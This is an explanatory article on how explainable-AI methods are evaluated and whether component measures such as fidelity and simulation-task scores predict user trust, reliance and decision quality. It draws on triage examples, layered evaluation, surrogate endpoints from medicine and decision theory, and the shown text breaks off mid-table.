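# Do evaluations of explanation components predict user trust and task performance?

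## The measures and the outcomes they are meant to predict

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Many current models use so many numerical parameters that nobody can read the reasons off the model directly, so researchers build separate methods to generate explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that most machine-learning work evaluates these explanations with computational scores and no human participants. User studies are slower, more expensive and comparatively rare. Researchers who rely on scores alone are assuming that an explanation with better scores will also serve its users better.

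Checking the assumption requires clear definitions, because the field has too many terms. At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, the researcher Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for judging explanations in 160 publications. The seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus*, edited by Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), defines a much shorter list and includes a worked case that helps clarify the terms.

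### A nurse, a ranking and an explanation

In a study design that Stumpf and colleagues sketch, a nurse must decide which of ten patients gets the one free bed in an intensive care unit. The nurse first chooses alone, then sees an AI model's ranking of the patients by urgency, with an explanation of why it ranked patient A above patient B, and makes a final choice. The model is right in 80% of the decisions, so a nurse who always follows it will give the bed to the wrong patient one time in five.

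The explanation system in this case has several separable components: the algorithm that generates the explanation, the way the screen shows it, and the interaction around it, such as making the nurse commit to a choice before seeing the ranking. A component score measures one of these parts without measuring the final decision. The outcome is what the explanation is for, mainly trust, reliance and task performance. A proxy is any easier measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome.

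Four kinds of explanation come up again and again.

- Feature scores give each input a number for how much it contributed. Low blood pressure might count heavily towards patient A's rank and age only slightly. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. When the input is an image, colouring each pixel by its score produces a heatmap, also called a saliency map.
- Nearest examples are earlier cases that resemble the present one, say three past patients whom the model ranked as equally urgent. A close relative is the prototype, a typical member of a category.
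- A counterfactual gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. Had patient B's oxygen level been four points lower, the model would have put B first.
- A rule states a condition and a result: if oxygen is below a threshold and the patient is over seventy, rank as urgent.

Most of these are local, meaning they concern one decision. Coverage is the share of a system's parts, or of the situations it is used in, for which an explanation holds. A feature score for patient A, for example, may hold only for that patient.

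### The ladder of measures

The criteria in the Dagstuhl report line up as a ladder that starts at the model and ends at the bed.

| Measure | What it captures in the triage case | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Whether the inputs in the explanation really drove the ranking | The model, sometimes with a reference that people have checked |
| Stability | Whether similar patients get similar explanations | The model, plus human judgement about what counts as similar |
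| Perceived understanding | How well the nurse believes they grasp the model | The nurse, by questionnaire |
| Actual understanding | Whether the nurse's picture of the model is accurate | The nurse, by a test |
| Trust | The nurse's attitude towards the system | The nurse, by questionnaire |
| Reliance | Whether the nurse follows the advice | The nurse's observed choices |
| Team performance | Whether the right patient gets the bed | The final choices, checked against the right answer |

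Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. A common test masks the inputs with the highest feature scores and runs the model again. If the ranking barely changes, the explanation identified the wrong inputs. Another measure, common with images, is the localisation score, which is how well a heatmap overlaps the object that a person marked. Baer and colleagues list weaknesses in both. Masking results depend on the masking method, and the localisation score assumes that the model used the marked region, which even a highly accurate model may not have done. For example, if a model recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate heatmap would highlight the water and get a poor localisation score.

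Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the advice is good. If the triage model ranks patients by the ward they came from, a faithful explanation will show that it does, but the recommendation will be just as bad.

An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar patients who receive the same model output. Measuring this requires choosing one measure of similarity for patients and another for explanations, which is why Stumpf and colleagues count the criterion as partly subjective. Stability means little by itself, since a method that gave every patient the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

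Researchers measure perceived understanding by asking users to rate statements like "I understand how the model works". They measure actual understanding with a test, usually a simulation task in which people predict the model's output. For example, the nurse sees a new set of patients with the explanation, but without the ranking, and predicts how the model will rank them. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's ranking, even where the model is wrong about the patients.

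Not every use of an explanation needs to be evaluated on every measure. For an auditor checking whether a system is fair or safe, Stumpf and colleagues set aside reliance and team performance, and put actual understanding, fidelity, stability and coverage among the measures that matter most. An auditor wants to know what the model does, so fidelity is close to being the goal. Decision support is harder to evaluate because its goal is a better decision, which fidelity does not measure directly.

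### Trust and reliance

Researchers have often used "trust" for both an attitude and a behaviour. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* for keeping them apart. They follow John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour that follows the system's advice. A questionnaire can measure trust, but reliance has to be observed, for instance by counting how often people switch to the system's answer after giving a different one.

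People can rely completely on a system they don't trust much. Near the end of a long shift, with several patients getting worse at once, a nurse might think the ranking system is mediocre and would say so on a questionnaire. But with no time to go through ten records, the nurse gives the bed to the top-ranked patient. Scharowski and colleagues list workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task among the factors besides trust that drive reliance, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. Trust and reliance do tend to be correlated, but loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's recommendation.

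Mixing the two up can make compatible results seem to conflict. Scharowski and colleagues compare an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, who reported that heatmaps and examples increased trust, with one by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, who reported that the style of explanation did not change trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed the machine's advice, while Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale, so both results could easily be true of the same system.

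More reliance isn't better in itself. Reliance is appropriate when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means refusing right advice. Even this leaves room for different sums, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) found when they reviewed 22 experiments for *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten of the experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, which in effect credits every correct final decision. Another ten looked only at cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differed and one of them was right. (The remaining two asked whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed.)

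The choice matters a good deal. Say the nurse makes 100 decisions, with these starting points:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first choice right | 60 | 10 |
| Nurse's first choice wrong | 20 | 10 |

A nurse who copies the AI every time makes 80 correct decisions. Under the traditional view, all 80 count as appropriate reliance, for a score of 80%. The second view excludes the 60 cases where the nurse and the AI were both right from the start, because agreement there doesn't show whether the nurse can tell good advice from bad. The remaining measures are how many of the 20 correctable mistakes the nurse corrected (all of them) and in how many of the 10 cases of misleading advice the nurse stood firm (none). Together, these results show that the nurse isn't checking the advice at all, which the 80% score doesn't show.

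### Why anyone expects the ladder to hold

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) explicitly links the measures to the outcomes in a conceptual model of explanation. Instruction in how to use a system gives the user an initial mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works. Experience with the system, including its explanations, refines that mental model, and the refined version should then lead to better performance and to appropriate trust and reliance. The paper introduces this whole chain with the words "by hypothesis".

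The chain begins with the goodness of an explanation and users' satisfaction with it, which are measured separately. Researchers who did not build the system judge goodness from a checklist. After working with the system, users rate their satisfaction on nearly the same items, such as whether the explanation has enough detail and seems complete. An explanation can do well on the checklist and still not satisfy users. Users can also feel satisfied when their understanding is incomplete or wrong.

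*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later version of the same work, breaks the model into separate hypotheses: that satisfying explanations will improve performance, that performance will depend on how correct and complete the user's mental model is, and that reliance will be appropriate if the user has had the chance to see how, when and why the AI fails. The paper also acknowledges that the diagram is deficient as psychology. It warns that some XAI researchers have treated good performance as a sign of a good mental model, an assumption that needs testing. If it goes untested, the claim that understanding improves performance becomes true by definition. A 1988 study cited in the paper gives some reason to doubt the assumption, since people could perform well at simulated industrial control with a limited or even incorrect grasp of the process.

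Baer and colleagues identify two early steps between an explanation and its outcomes. The explanation has to reflect the model accurately, and that accuracy has to lead to human understanding. A large literature deals with the first step, which is the only one that fidelity scores provide evidence about. Baer and colleagues describe the second as largely untested. Decision support adds a third step, in which understanding has to lead to a better choice of patient.

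### Three kinds of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed the usual way of sorting studies, by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations against a formal definition of quality, such as fidelity or stability, without involving people. It is inexpensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it fits best once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or score being used. It can also suit immature methods, or cases where experimenting on people would be unethical.

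In human-grounded evaluation, real people do simplified tasks. Volunteers with no medical training might see invented patient records and predict the model's output, or choose the better of two explanations. This works for general questions, such as which explanations people understand under time pressure, and researchers can draw on a larger and cheaper pool of participants.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the real task, or a shortened form of it, with the people who do that task. For example, nurses would triage patients, and researchers would measure the quality of their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as strong evidence because it directly tests what the system is for. They also propose a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by humans help with the same task.

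A study can use a measure high on the ladder and still be unrealistic. Researchers can measure reliance by giving crowd workers a task they would never otherwise do. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

Doshi-Velez and Kim advised that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". They left open which proxies suit which applications. To find out, they suggested building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and performance on the task in each cell, then looking for the factors that explain the pattern. They admitted that this would be expensive, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

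### What "predict" can mean

There are at least three ways to read the question of whether component scores and measures of understanding predict trust, reliance and team performance, and evidence for one reading is not evidence for the others.

1. Better-scoring methods give better outcomes. If counterfactuals beat feature scores on fidelity, nurses who get counterfactuals choose better. A hospital deciding which method to install needs this to be true.
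2. Better-scoring explanations of single cases give better outcomes. Within one method, nurses choose better on the patients whose explanations happen to score well. A system that hid its weak explanations would depend on this.
3. Users who understand more do better. Nurses who can predict the model's rankings also make better use of them. This is the claim behind using a simulation task to stand in for a decision.

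Machine translation researchers have long known that automatic scores can differ from human judgements. BLEU is an automatic score that compares a translation's wording with a human reference. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) reports that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgement is above 0.9 across whole systems but below 0.5 across single sentences. BLEU is therefore more reliable for comparing systems than for judging individual sentences. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes several studies of text metrics in which the correlation also depends on the level of analysis.

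Medicine has a parallel for the gap between the first and third readings. Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that matters, such as death. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* sets out two kinds of evidence needed to justify the substitution. Patients with better surrogate values must fare better, and treatments that improve the surrogate must improve the outcome correspondingly. The first does not guarantee the second because, as *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses* explains, a treatment may change the surrogate without changing the final outcome, and only a pooled analysis of several trials can measure the link between a treatment's effects on the two.

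In triage, too, experienced nurses may be both quicker to work out how the model behaves and better at choosing patients, which would produce a substantial correlation between understanding and performance. A new explanation could then raise everyone's score on the simulation task without changing any admissions. A similar problem arises across individual cases, because explanations may score best on clear-cut patients, whom nurses would have judged correctly anyway.

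Baer and colleagues point out that explanation methods differ in appearance, sparsity and complexity as well as fidelity, so a difference in outcomes between methods need not come from fidelity. Wei advises including at least five systems when testing whether a metric tracks human judgement at the system level. By that standard, a study of three heatmap methods can provide very little evidence about the first reading, however many participants it has.

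## How layered evaluation reasons from parts to outcomes

Comparing many explanation methods on real decisions takes a lot of time and money, so evaluators may test the parts of a system instead. In layered evaluation, they test each stage against its own criteria so that they can find where a failure started. The method comes from work on adaptive systems, which are programs that change their behaviour to suit the user, and it is older than most research on explainable AI.

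### From adaptive textbooks to recommender systems

Suppose an online textbook is designed to skip material a student already knows. If its students learn no more than students with an ordinary textbook, the program may have misjudged what they knew, or it may have judged correctly and then skipped the wrong pages, and the exam results would look the same in both cases.

Brusilovsky, Karagiannidis and Sampson (2004), in *Layered evaluation of adaptive learning systems*, proposed evaluating adaptation at two layers as an alternative to evaluating such systems "as a whole". The first layer is user modelling, or what the program infers about the student, and the second is adaptation decision making, or what it does with that inference. They showed the difference this makes by revisiting an earlier evaluation of InterBook, a system for adaptive electronic textbooks.

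Paramythis and Weibelzahl (2005), in *A Decomposition Model for the Layered Evaluation of Interactive Adaptive Systems*, combined two previous proposals into a finer division with five stages. Applied to the textbook, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What the textbook does | A fault that a test could find |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting input data | Logs quiz answers and time on each page | The log loses answers when the connection drops |
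| Interpreting the data | Treats ten minutes on a page as careful reading | The student had left the room |
| Modelling the current state of the "world" | Estimates that the student knows fractions | A proper fractions test disagrees |
| Deciding on an adaptation | Skips the introduction to fractions | Teachers with the same information would keep it |
| Applying the adaptation | Greys out the link to the introduction | The student thinks the link is broken |

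A developer can isolate a stage by giving it input that is known to be good. To test the decision stage, for example, the developer writes accurate student profiles by hand and asks teachers whether they would skip the same pages as the program. If they wouldn't, the fault is in the decision rule rather than the logging. However, this test leaves out the rough profiles the program really produces. A rule that skips a whole chapter because of one estimate could pass the test and still work badly when the estimate is slightly off.

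Brusilovsky and colleagues claimed benefits only for developers, who can use separate tests to diagnose problems in a system they are still building. This use doesn't require assuming that a system with five good stages will help students learn more. *Layered Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Manouselis, Karagiannidis and Sampson, 2014) later adapted the framework to programs that suggest items to users. It used the framework to reanalyse one system's past evaluation results, which is also diagnosis rather than prediction because the results were already known.

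### The frameworks in explainable AI

In explainable AI, the order of the tests became more important. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) arranges design and evaluation in three nested layers. The outer layer is the system's goals, such as justified trust or better decisions. The middle layer is the interface that presents the explanations, and the innermost is the algorithm that generates them. Designers work inwards from the goals to an algorithm that can meet them. Evaluators check the algorithm first, then whether users understand the interface and are satisfied with it, and only then trust, reliance and task performance.

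Evaluation follows this order because, as Mohseni et al. warn, any unreliability in the algorithm will propagate to the outer layers and can make the results there misleading. If nurses do badly with a new explanation and nobody has checked its fidelity, evaluators can't tell whether the nurses misread a good explanation or correctly read a bad one. Mohseni et al. also cite researcher Bernease Herman's concern that, because people like simple explanations, relying on human judgement may reward persuasive explanations over accurate ones.

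The worked case is a news site with an assistant that flags fake news, which a team of eight university researchers developed over a year. After reviewing the explanations, the team removed mislabelled and unrelated articles from the data, and the model improved. Tests with users then showed that keywords with low scores had a negative effect, so the team displayed less. Finally, after a round of outcome studies, an analysis of users' mental models showed that an imbalance in the dataset had made the model more confident about fake news than about true news. The algorithm had already passed several rounds of design and testing, yet this fault at the centre of the system was found only in the outermost layer of evaluation. That is a good reason not to treat the inner tests as settled once they are done.

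Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, make a fuller case for validating the building blocks separately. They point out that even LIME contains three independent algorithmic parts: one represents the input as features that people can interpret, one samples data, and one generates the explanation. A user study of the complete system can't establish which part is responsible for a good or bad result. They compare their approach to software testing, where developers test each component alone (unit tests), then components working together (integration tests), then the whole application (system tests), and finally whether the application meets its users' needs (acceptance tests).

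The comparison is apt partly because Sokol and Vogt want evaluation at every level, just as good software developers don't stop at unit tests. But they also expect to save work, since their framework requires only algorithmic validation for a new algorithm that produces a well-established type of explanation, such as counterfactuals. Their reason is that researchers have already tested the type thoroughly with people. Yet they also say that results from user studies do not necessarily transfer from one use to another, so skipping new user studies seems safe only where somebody has tested counterfactuals on a similar task with similar users.

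Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, are more cautious about inferring one step from another. Building on Hoffman and colleagues' chain from explanation to understanding to outcomes, they argue that evaluators cannot deduce a user's understanding from the fidelity of the information or from the user's satisfaction with it. Measuring outcomes directly gives little idea of why a method worked or failed. For example, trust might rise merely because an explanation makes an output look justified. They add that the assumption behind outcome measures, that explanations work by improving understanding, is "rarely tested".

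The Dagstuhl seminar favored doing the technical checks first. Stumpf and colleagues advise checking that an explanation is mathematically sound before running user studies on it. They add the condition that the model being explained should already predict well on new data. Sokol and Vogt list model quality among the things that evaluators rarely consider, although it can skew the results of a user study.

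Which checks deserve priority also depends on how the explanation will be used. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) also uses layers, but they are layers of design decisions, in which the medical domain and the AI system shape the explanation and all three shape the evaluation. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 experts and 32 crowd workers with experience of investing to rate the importance of 12 criteria on a five-point scale for several uses of explanations. For auditing a model, fidelity averaged 4.66 and completeness 4.28. For decision support, fidelity averaged 4.22, slightly below communicating the model's uncertainty (4.31) and disclosing the explanation's own limits (4.24), while completeness averaged 3.34. These ratings are opinions about what people would need, and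 Liao and colleagues caution that they may not reflect actual behaviour.

They also suggest using the ratings as a basis for weights, so that a method's component scores can be combined into one score for each use. But a weighted sum lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, whereas the argument about spreading errors implies that a good interface can't make up for a broken algorithm. Suppose the ratings themselves serve as weights for three of the decision-support criteria: fidelity (4.22), ease of understanding (4.07) and communicating uncertainty (4.31). A method that scores 0 on fidelity and 1 on the other two gets a weighted average of 0.67, which beats the 0.60 of a method that scores 0.6 on all three, even though the first method's explanations have nothing to do with the model. Anyone who accepts the argument about spreading errors should at least add a minimum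 score for fidelity.

### Blaming a part

Layered evaluation was designed specifically to trace a bad outcome to a faulty part. Doing so requires evidence that the part caused the outcome, not just that both are bad. Suppose nurses make worse choices with the triage explanations than without them, and a masking test shows that the explanations highlight the wrong inputs. If the nurses never opened the explanation panel, improving fidelity won't change whom they admit. If the explanations are also too long to read on a busy shift, fixing the algorithm alone may not improve the outcome.

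Evaluators can find out by repairing or replacing the suspect part and measuring the outcome again. This can be fairly easy. Someone who knows the triage model well could write accurate explanations by hand for twenty patients, much like the human-written baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. If nurses still choose badly with those explanations, the algorithm isn't the only problem and may not be a problem at all.

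Component scores also have no agreed passing threshold. A fidelity score of 0.7 might be too low for one task and sufficient for another. Still, if the outcome is poor, a developer who has tested the components can identify possible causes with less guesswork than one who has measured only the outcome.

### Good outcomes from unsound parts

An explanation doesn't need sound parts to win trust. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the request was small, others agreed about as often when given an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as when given a real one. Sokol and Vogt cite the study as evidence that the act of explaining can create trust even without meaningful content. Researchers now call such explanations placebic, and Mohseni et al. mention proposals to use them as a baseline, so that researchers can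 measure what an explanation's content adds.

Task performance can also improve without fidelity. In the earlier example, the nurse's first choice is right in 70 of 100 decisions and the AI is right in 80. If a false but convincing explanation gets the nurse to copy the AI every time, the nurse makes 80 correct decisions instead of 70. An explanation might also help by making the nurse look at the record again. In one experiment, heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier helped users about as much as real ones.

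Some inaccuracy can be useful. Sokol and Vogt give the example of an underground map, which distorts distances and directions but serves passengers well because they only need to know the order of the stops and where to change trains.

But the copying nurse's ten extra correct decisions depend entirely on the model staying accurate. If the model's accuracy drops to 60% after the hospital changes its equipment, the nurse's drops to 60% too, ten points worse than working alone. Sokol and Vogt call an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one a wasted effort. This risk seems the better argument for checking fidelity early. Auditing needs no such argument, because there fidelity is almost the goal itself.

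Putting the technical checks first also saves money on user studies, but it is worthwhile only if the checks have some predictive value. Suppose that 5 of 20 candidate methods would help nurses, and that a fidelity test passes 4 of those 5 and 6 of the other 15. The hospital then runs 10 user studies instead of 20 and misses one useful method, which is probably a good trade-off. If the test passed useful and useless methods at the same rate, it could still halve the number of studies, but it would also miss about half of the useful methods, which is no better than choosing methods at random.

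### Sound parts, poor outcomes

The reverse inference, from good parts to a good outcome, matters most for this topic, but there is direct evidence against a simple version of it. Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation, so fidelity isn't in doubt. But Sokol and Vogt cite research in which people found the formulation of linear models confusing, and in which drawings of decision trees led people to wrongly pick the root feature as the most important.

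A defender of layered evaluation can fairly reply that these failures lie in another part, the presentation, and that a proper test of it would have caught them. Even if every part passes its own test, though, the outcome can still be disappointing for a few reasons.

One possibility is that the tests covered different things. The fake-news team filtered out features with very low scores to keep the display simple, knowing this would make the explanations somewhat less faithful. A fidelity score measured before filtering would describe an explanation that no user saw. Integration tests are meant to catch such mismatches, but they are easy to skip when different people build the algorithm and the interface.

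Much of what determines the outcome also lies outside the explanation system. The nurse may have thirty seconds per patient, or may expect more blame for overruling the AI than for following it. The explanation may also contain no information that would change the best choice, in which case it can't improve the nurse's decision.

Evaluators can make the inference valid by adding layers until one of them tests nurses making real decisions. But that layer measures the outcome directly, so they no longer need to infer it.

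### Chained correlations

Component scores may be useful even if they don't guarantee better outcomes, as long as better scores tend to go with better outcomes. But researchers can't establish this by combining one study in which fidelity correlates with understanding and another in which understanding correlates with performance. Even when both correlations are positive, fidelity and performance can be uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

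Let *a* be the correlation between score and understanding, and *b* the correlation between understanding and performance. The correlation between score and performance then has to lie within these limits:

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If both links are 0.6, the product *ab* is 0.36 and the square root is 0.64, so the end-to-end correlation can be anything from −0.28 to 1. This range is easier to see if we treat each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.6 is an angle of about 53 degrees. The two outer arrows are each 53 degrees from the middle one, so they can point in the same direction, where the cosine is 1, or be as much as 106 degrees apart, where it is −0.28.

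| Correlation of each link | If all influence passes along the chain | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.28 | 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.22 | −0.94 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 1 |

People who multiply the links and expect 0.36 assume that the score affects performance only through understanding, that nothing else influences both, and that the relations are linear. Unless other influences happen to cancel out, all three assumptions must hold for the estimate to be right. When both links are positive, the correlation between score and performance is certain to be positive only if the squares of the two links add up to more than 1. Two links of 0.7 fall just short, because their squares add up to 0.98.

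A negative or zero result can arise under ordinary conditions. Suppose that more faithful explanations are also longer. Suppose also that, with everything measured in standard deviations, each unit of fidelity raises understanding by 0.6, and each unit of understanding improves the nurse's decisions by about 0.94. Each unit of fidelity then improves decisions by 0.56 through understanding. If the extra reading time worsens decisions by 0.56, the gain disappears. Fidelity still has a correlation of 0.6 with understanding, and understanding has a correlation of 0.6 with the quality of decisions, but fidelity has no correlation with the quality of decisions.

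The links in real studies can easily be weaker than 0.6. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, self-reported reliance explained 18% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.42. With two links of that strength, the correlation between the score and the outcome could be anywhere from about −0.65 to 1. The extremes are probably rare in practice, but finding out how close a particular system is to them requires measuring the score and the outcome together.

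The limits also hold only if all three correlations describe the same units, and in this field they often don't. Fidelity is a property of an explanation or a method, so researchers usually correlate it with understanding across explanations or methods, but they usually correlate understanding with performance across users. When the units differ in this way, the formula doesn't apply, and the two correlations can't be used to infer how fidelity relates to performance.

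### The standard from medicine

Medical researchers have a well-developed way of deciding when an easier measurement, called a surrogate endpoint, may replace the outcome. They learned its value from heart drugs that improved the surrogate but increased deaths. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo in patients whose irregular beats responded to treatment. According to the trial's 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

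In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that for a surrogate to be valid, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, researchers check whether the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If it does, then among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment they received should make no difference to the outcome.

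The same check works for a simulation task. For example, 100 nurses could get feature scores and another 100 could get counterfactuals. All of them would take the simulation test and then make triage decisions.

| | Feature scores | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses who pass the simulation test | 40 | 70 |
| Correct decisions among nurses who pass | 80% | 74% |
| Correct decisions among nurses who fail | 60% | 54% |
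| Correct decisions overall | 68% | 68% |

In both groups, nurses who pass the test make far better decisions than nurses who fail, and 30 more nurses pass with counterfactuals. An evaluator who saw only those two facts would recommend counterfactuals, even though patients would be no better off. The evaluator could detect the problem by checking Prentice's criterion, which fails because nurses with the same test result make correct decisions six percentage points less often with counterfactuals. If the criterion had held, the extra passes would have raised correct decisions to 74%.

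Checking the criterion requires measuring the true outcome, so the surrogate can't replace that measurement in the first study. A small study could also miss a six-point difference and wrongly approve the surrogate. Statisticians including Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs therefore developed an approach that pools many trials and separately measures the two kinds of evidence set out in the CONSORT-Surrogate guideline. Individual-level surrogacy is their term for the link between the surrogate and the outcome across patients, after accounting for treatment. Trial-level surrogacy is the link between treatments' effects on the surrogate and their effects on the outcome. Judging a new drug by its effect on the surrogate requires trial-level evidence.

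| In medicine | In explainable AI |
|---|---|
| Patient | User |
| Treatment | Explanation method |
| Surrogate endpoint | Score on a simulation task |
| True outcome | Appropriate reliance or quality of decisions |
| Individual-level surrogacy | Users who predict the model better also decide better |
| Trial-level surrogacy | Methods that improve prediction more also improve decisions more |

Simulation tasks fit this scheme well because each user has a score. Fidelity fits less well because it is a property of the explanation, so every user who sees the same explanation gets the same value. Fidelity therefore can't be an individual-level surrogate in the ordinary sense, and the case for using it as a stand-in has to rest on comparisons between methods or between explanations.

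Trial-level evidence for explanations would need a set of experiments that each compare a method with a control and measure both the proxy and the decisions. Researchers could plot each experiment as a point, with the gain in the proxy against the improvement in decisions. They could then measure how closely the points follow a line and estimate how large a gain in the proxy must be before they can expect decisions to improve.

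A line that fits a dozen feature-score methods might not fit counterfactuals, and one fitted to loan decisions might not fit triage. Medical researchers likewise validate a surrogate for a particular disease and kind of treatment, since a new drug may work through a different mechanism. Sokol and Vogt hope for a library of tested building blocks that designers can combine into new systems. To support predictions about outcomes, the library would have to record which score predicted which outcome for each block, and for which users and task.

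## How much an explanation can improve a decision in theory

If an experiment finds that an explanation didn't improve people's decisions, the explanation may have been bad, or the task may have left little for any explanation to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) offer a way to tell which in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Before running an experiment, evaluators calculate the most that anyone could gain by making full use of the available information. Afterwards, they compare people's actual gain with that maximum. This is useful because disappointing results are common. In a meta-analysis the paper cites, explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

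Guo and colleagues' method comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. They start with the decision rather than the algorithm, which layered evaluators usually test first.

### The value of a signal

Their main example is a doctor who must decide whether a patient should have a biopsy. A decision task like this has four parts:

- The states are the ways the world might be. The patient either has the disease or doesn't.
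- The actions are the doctor's options, which are to do a biopsy or not.
- The utility function gives a number to each combination of action and state. Say that a biopsy is worth 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and that no biopsy is worth 0.5 either way.
- The prior is the probability of each state before the doctor learns anything about this patient. Say that 40% of patients are ill.

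A signal is anything the doctor can observe before choosing, such as an X-ray, a model's prediction or an explanation. To find out what a signal is worth, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal agent that knows exactly how often each signal goes with each state. After seeing the signal, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of disease, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The value of information is how much better the agent does, on average, with the signal *V* than with the prior alone:

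value of *V* = E[ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V*] ] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the state, *u* is the utility and E means the average.

With only the prior, the agent has to treat every patient alike. Giving everyone a biopsy is worth 0.4 on average and giving no one a biopsy is worth 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5.

Now suppose that half of the patients have a certain sign on their X-rays, and that 70% of patients with the sign are ill, compared with 10% of those without it. The agent does biopsies only on patients with the sign. Those patients average 0.7 and the others 0.5, for an overall average of 0.6, so the sign is worth 0.1. (A perfect test would be worth 0.2, because the 40% who are ill would score 1 and everyone else 0.5.)

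Suppose instead that the sign splits patients into groups with risks of 45% and 35%. A biopsy is worthwhile only if the risk is above 50%, so the agent still does no biopsies and still averages 0.5. A doctor who knew about the sign would have more accurate beliefs about each patient, but the sign never changes the best choice, so its value is zero. A heatmap that highlighted the sign couldn't raise that value, however faithful, stable or easy to understand it was.

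### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal agent that already has the model's inputs and prediction, if the explanation method uses nothing else. The paper counts LIME, SHAP, nearest examples and counterfactuals as methods of this kind. The agent could work out the explanation itself, so seeing it can't help the agent tell apart patients who looked the same before.

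The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without knowing anything more about the state, then A is worth at least as much as B in every decision task. Someone who has the inputs and the prediction can produce the explanation by running the explanation method, so the inputs and prediction are worth at least as much as all three together. The reverse also holds, because someone who has all three can ignore the explanation. Adding the explanation therefore leaves the value of the information unchanged.

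By the same reasoning, the prediction itself is worthless to an ideal agent that has all of the model's inputs. But if the model also uses a blood test that the doctor hasn't seen, its prediction may give the doctor new information.

People who expect such an explanation to help are therefore assuming that its users don't already get everything they could out of the inputs, which is usually a safe assumption. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In standard information theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but they are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. Decrypting them creates usable information, even though it adds no new information in the standard sense.

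In the biopsy example, suppose that the sign with risks of 70% and 10% is hard to see, and that a doctor misreads it in a quarter of the X-rays. The risk is then 55% among patients who seem to have the sign and 25% among the others. A doctor who chooses sensibly based on those risks averages 0.525. An explanation that made the sign easy to see would raise the average to 0.6, but it would not help an ideal agent.

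Guo and colleagues call this kind of doctor misinformed. They also consider people who know the right probabilities but don't reliably choose the best action, perhaps because they are short of time. Explanations may help these people judge whether the model's prediction is correct, and therefore whether to follow it. People who know nothing about how the inputs or predictions relate to the disease are harder to help, because feature scores would mean nothing to them. They would need something more direct, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

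### Three values and how to measure them

The framework contains three measures of what an explanation could be worth or is worth.

| Value | What evaluators compare | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | An ideal agent with the inputs, and one with only the prior | Past cases with known answers |
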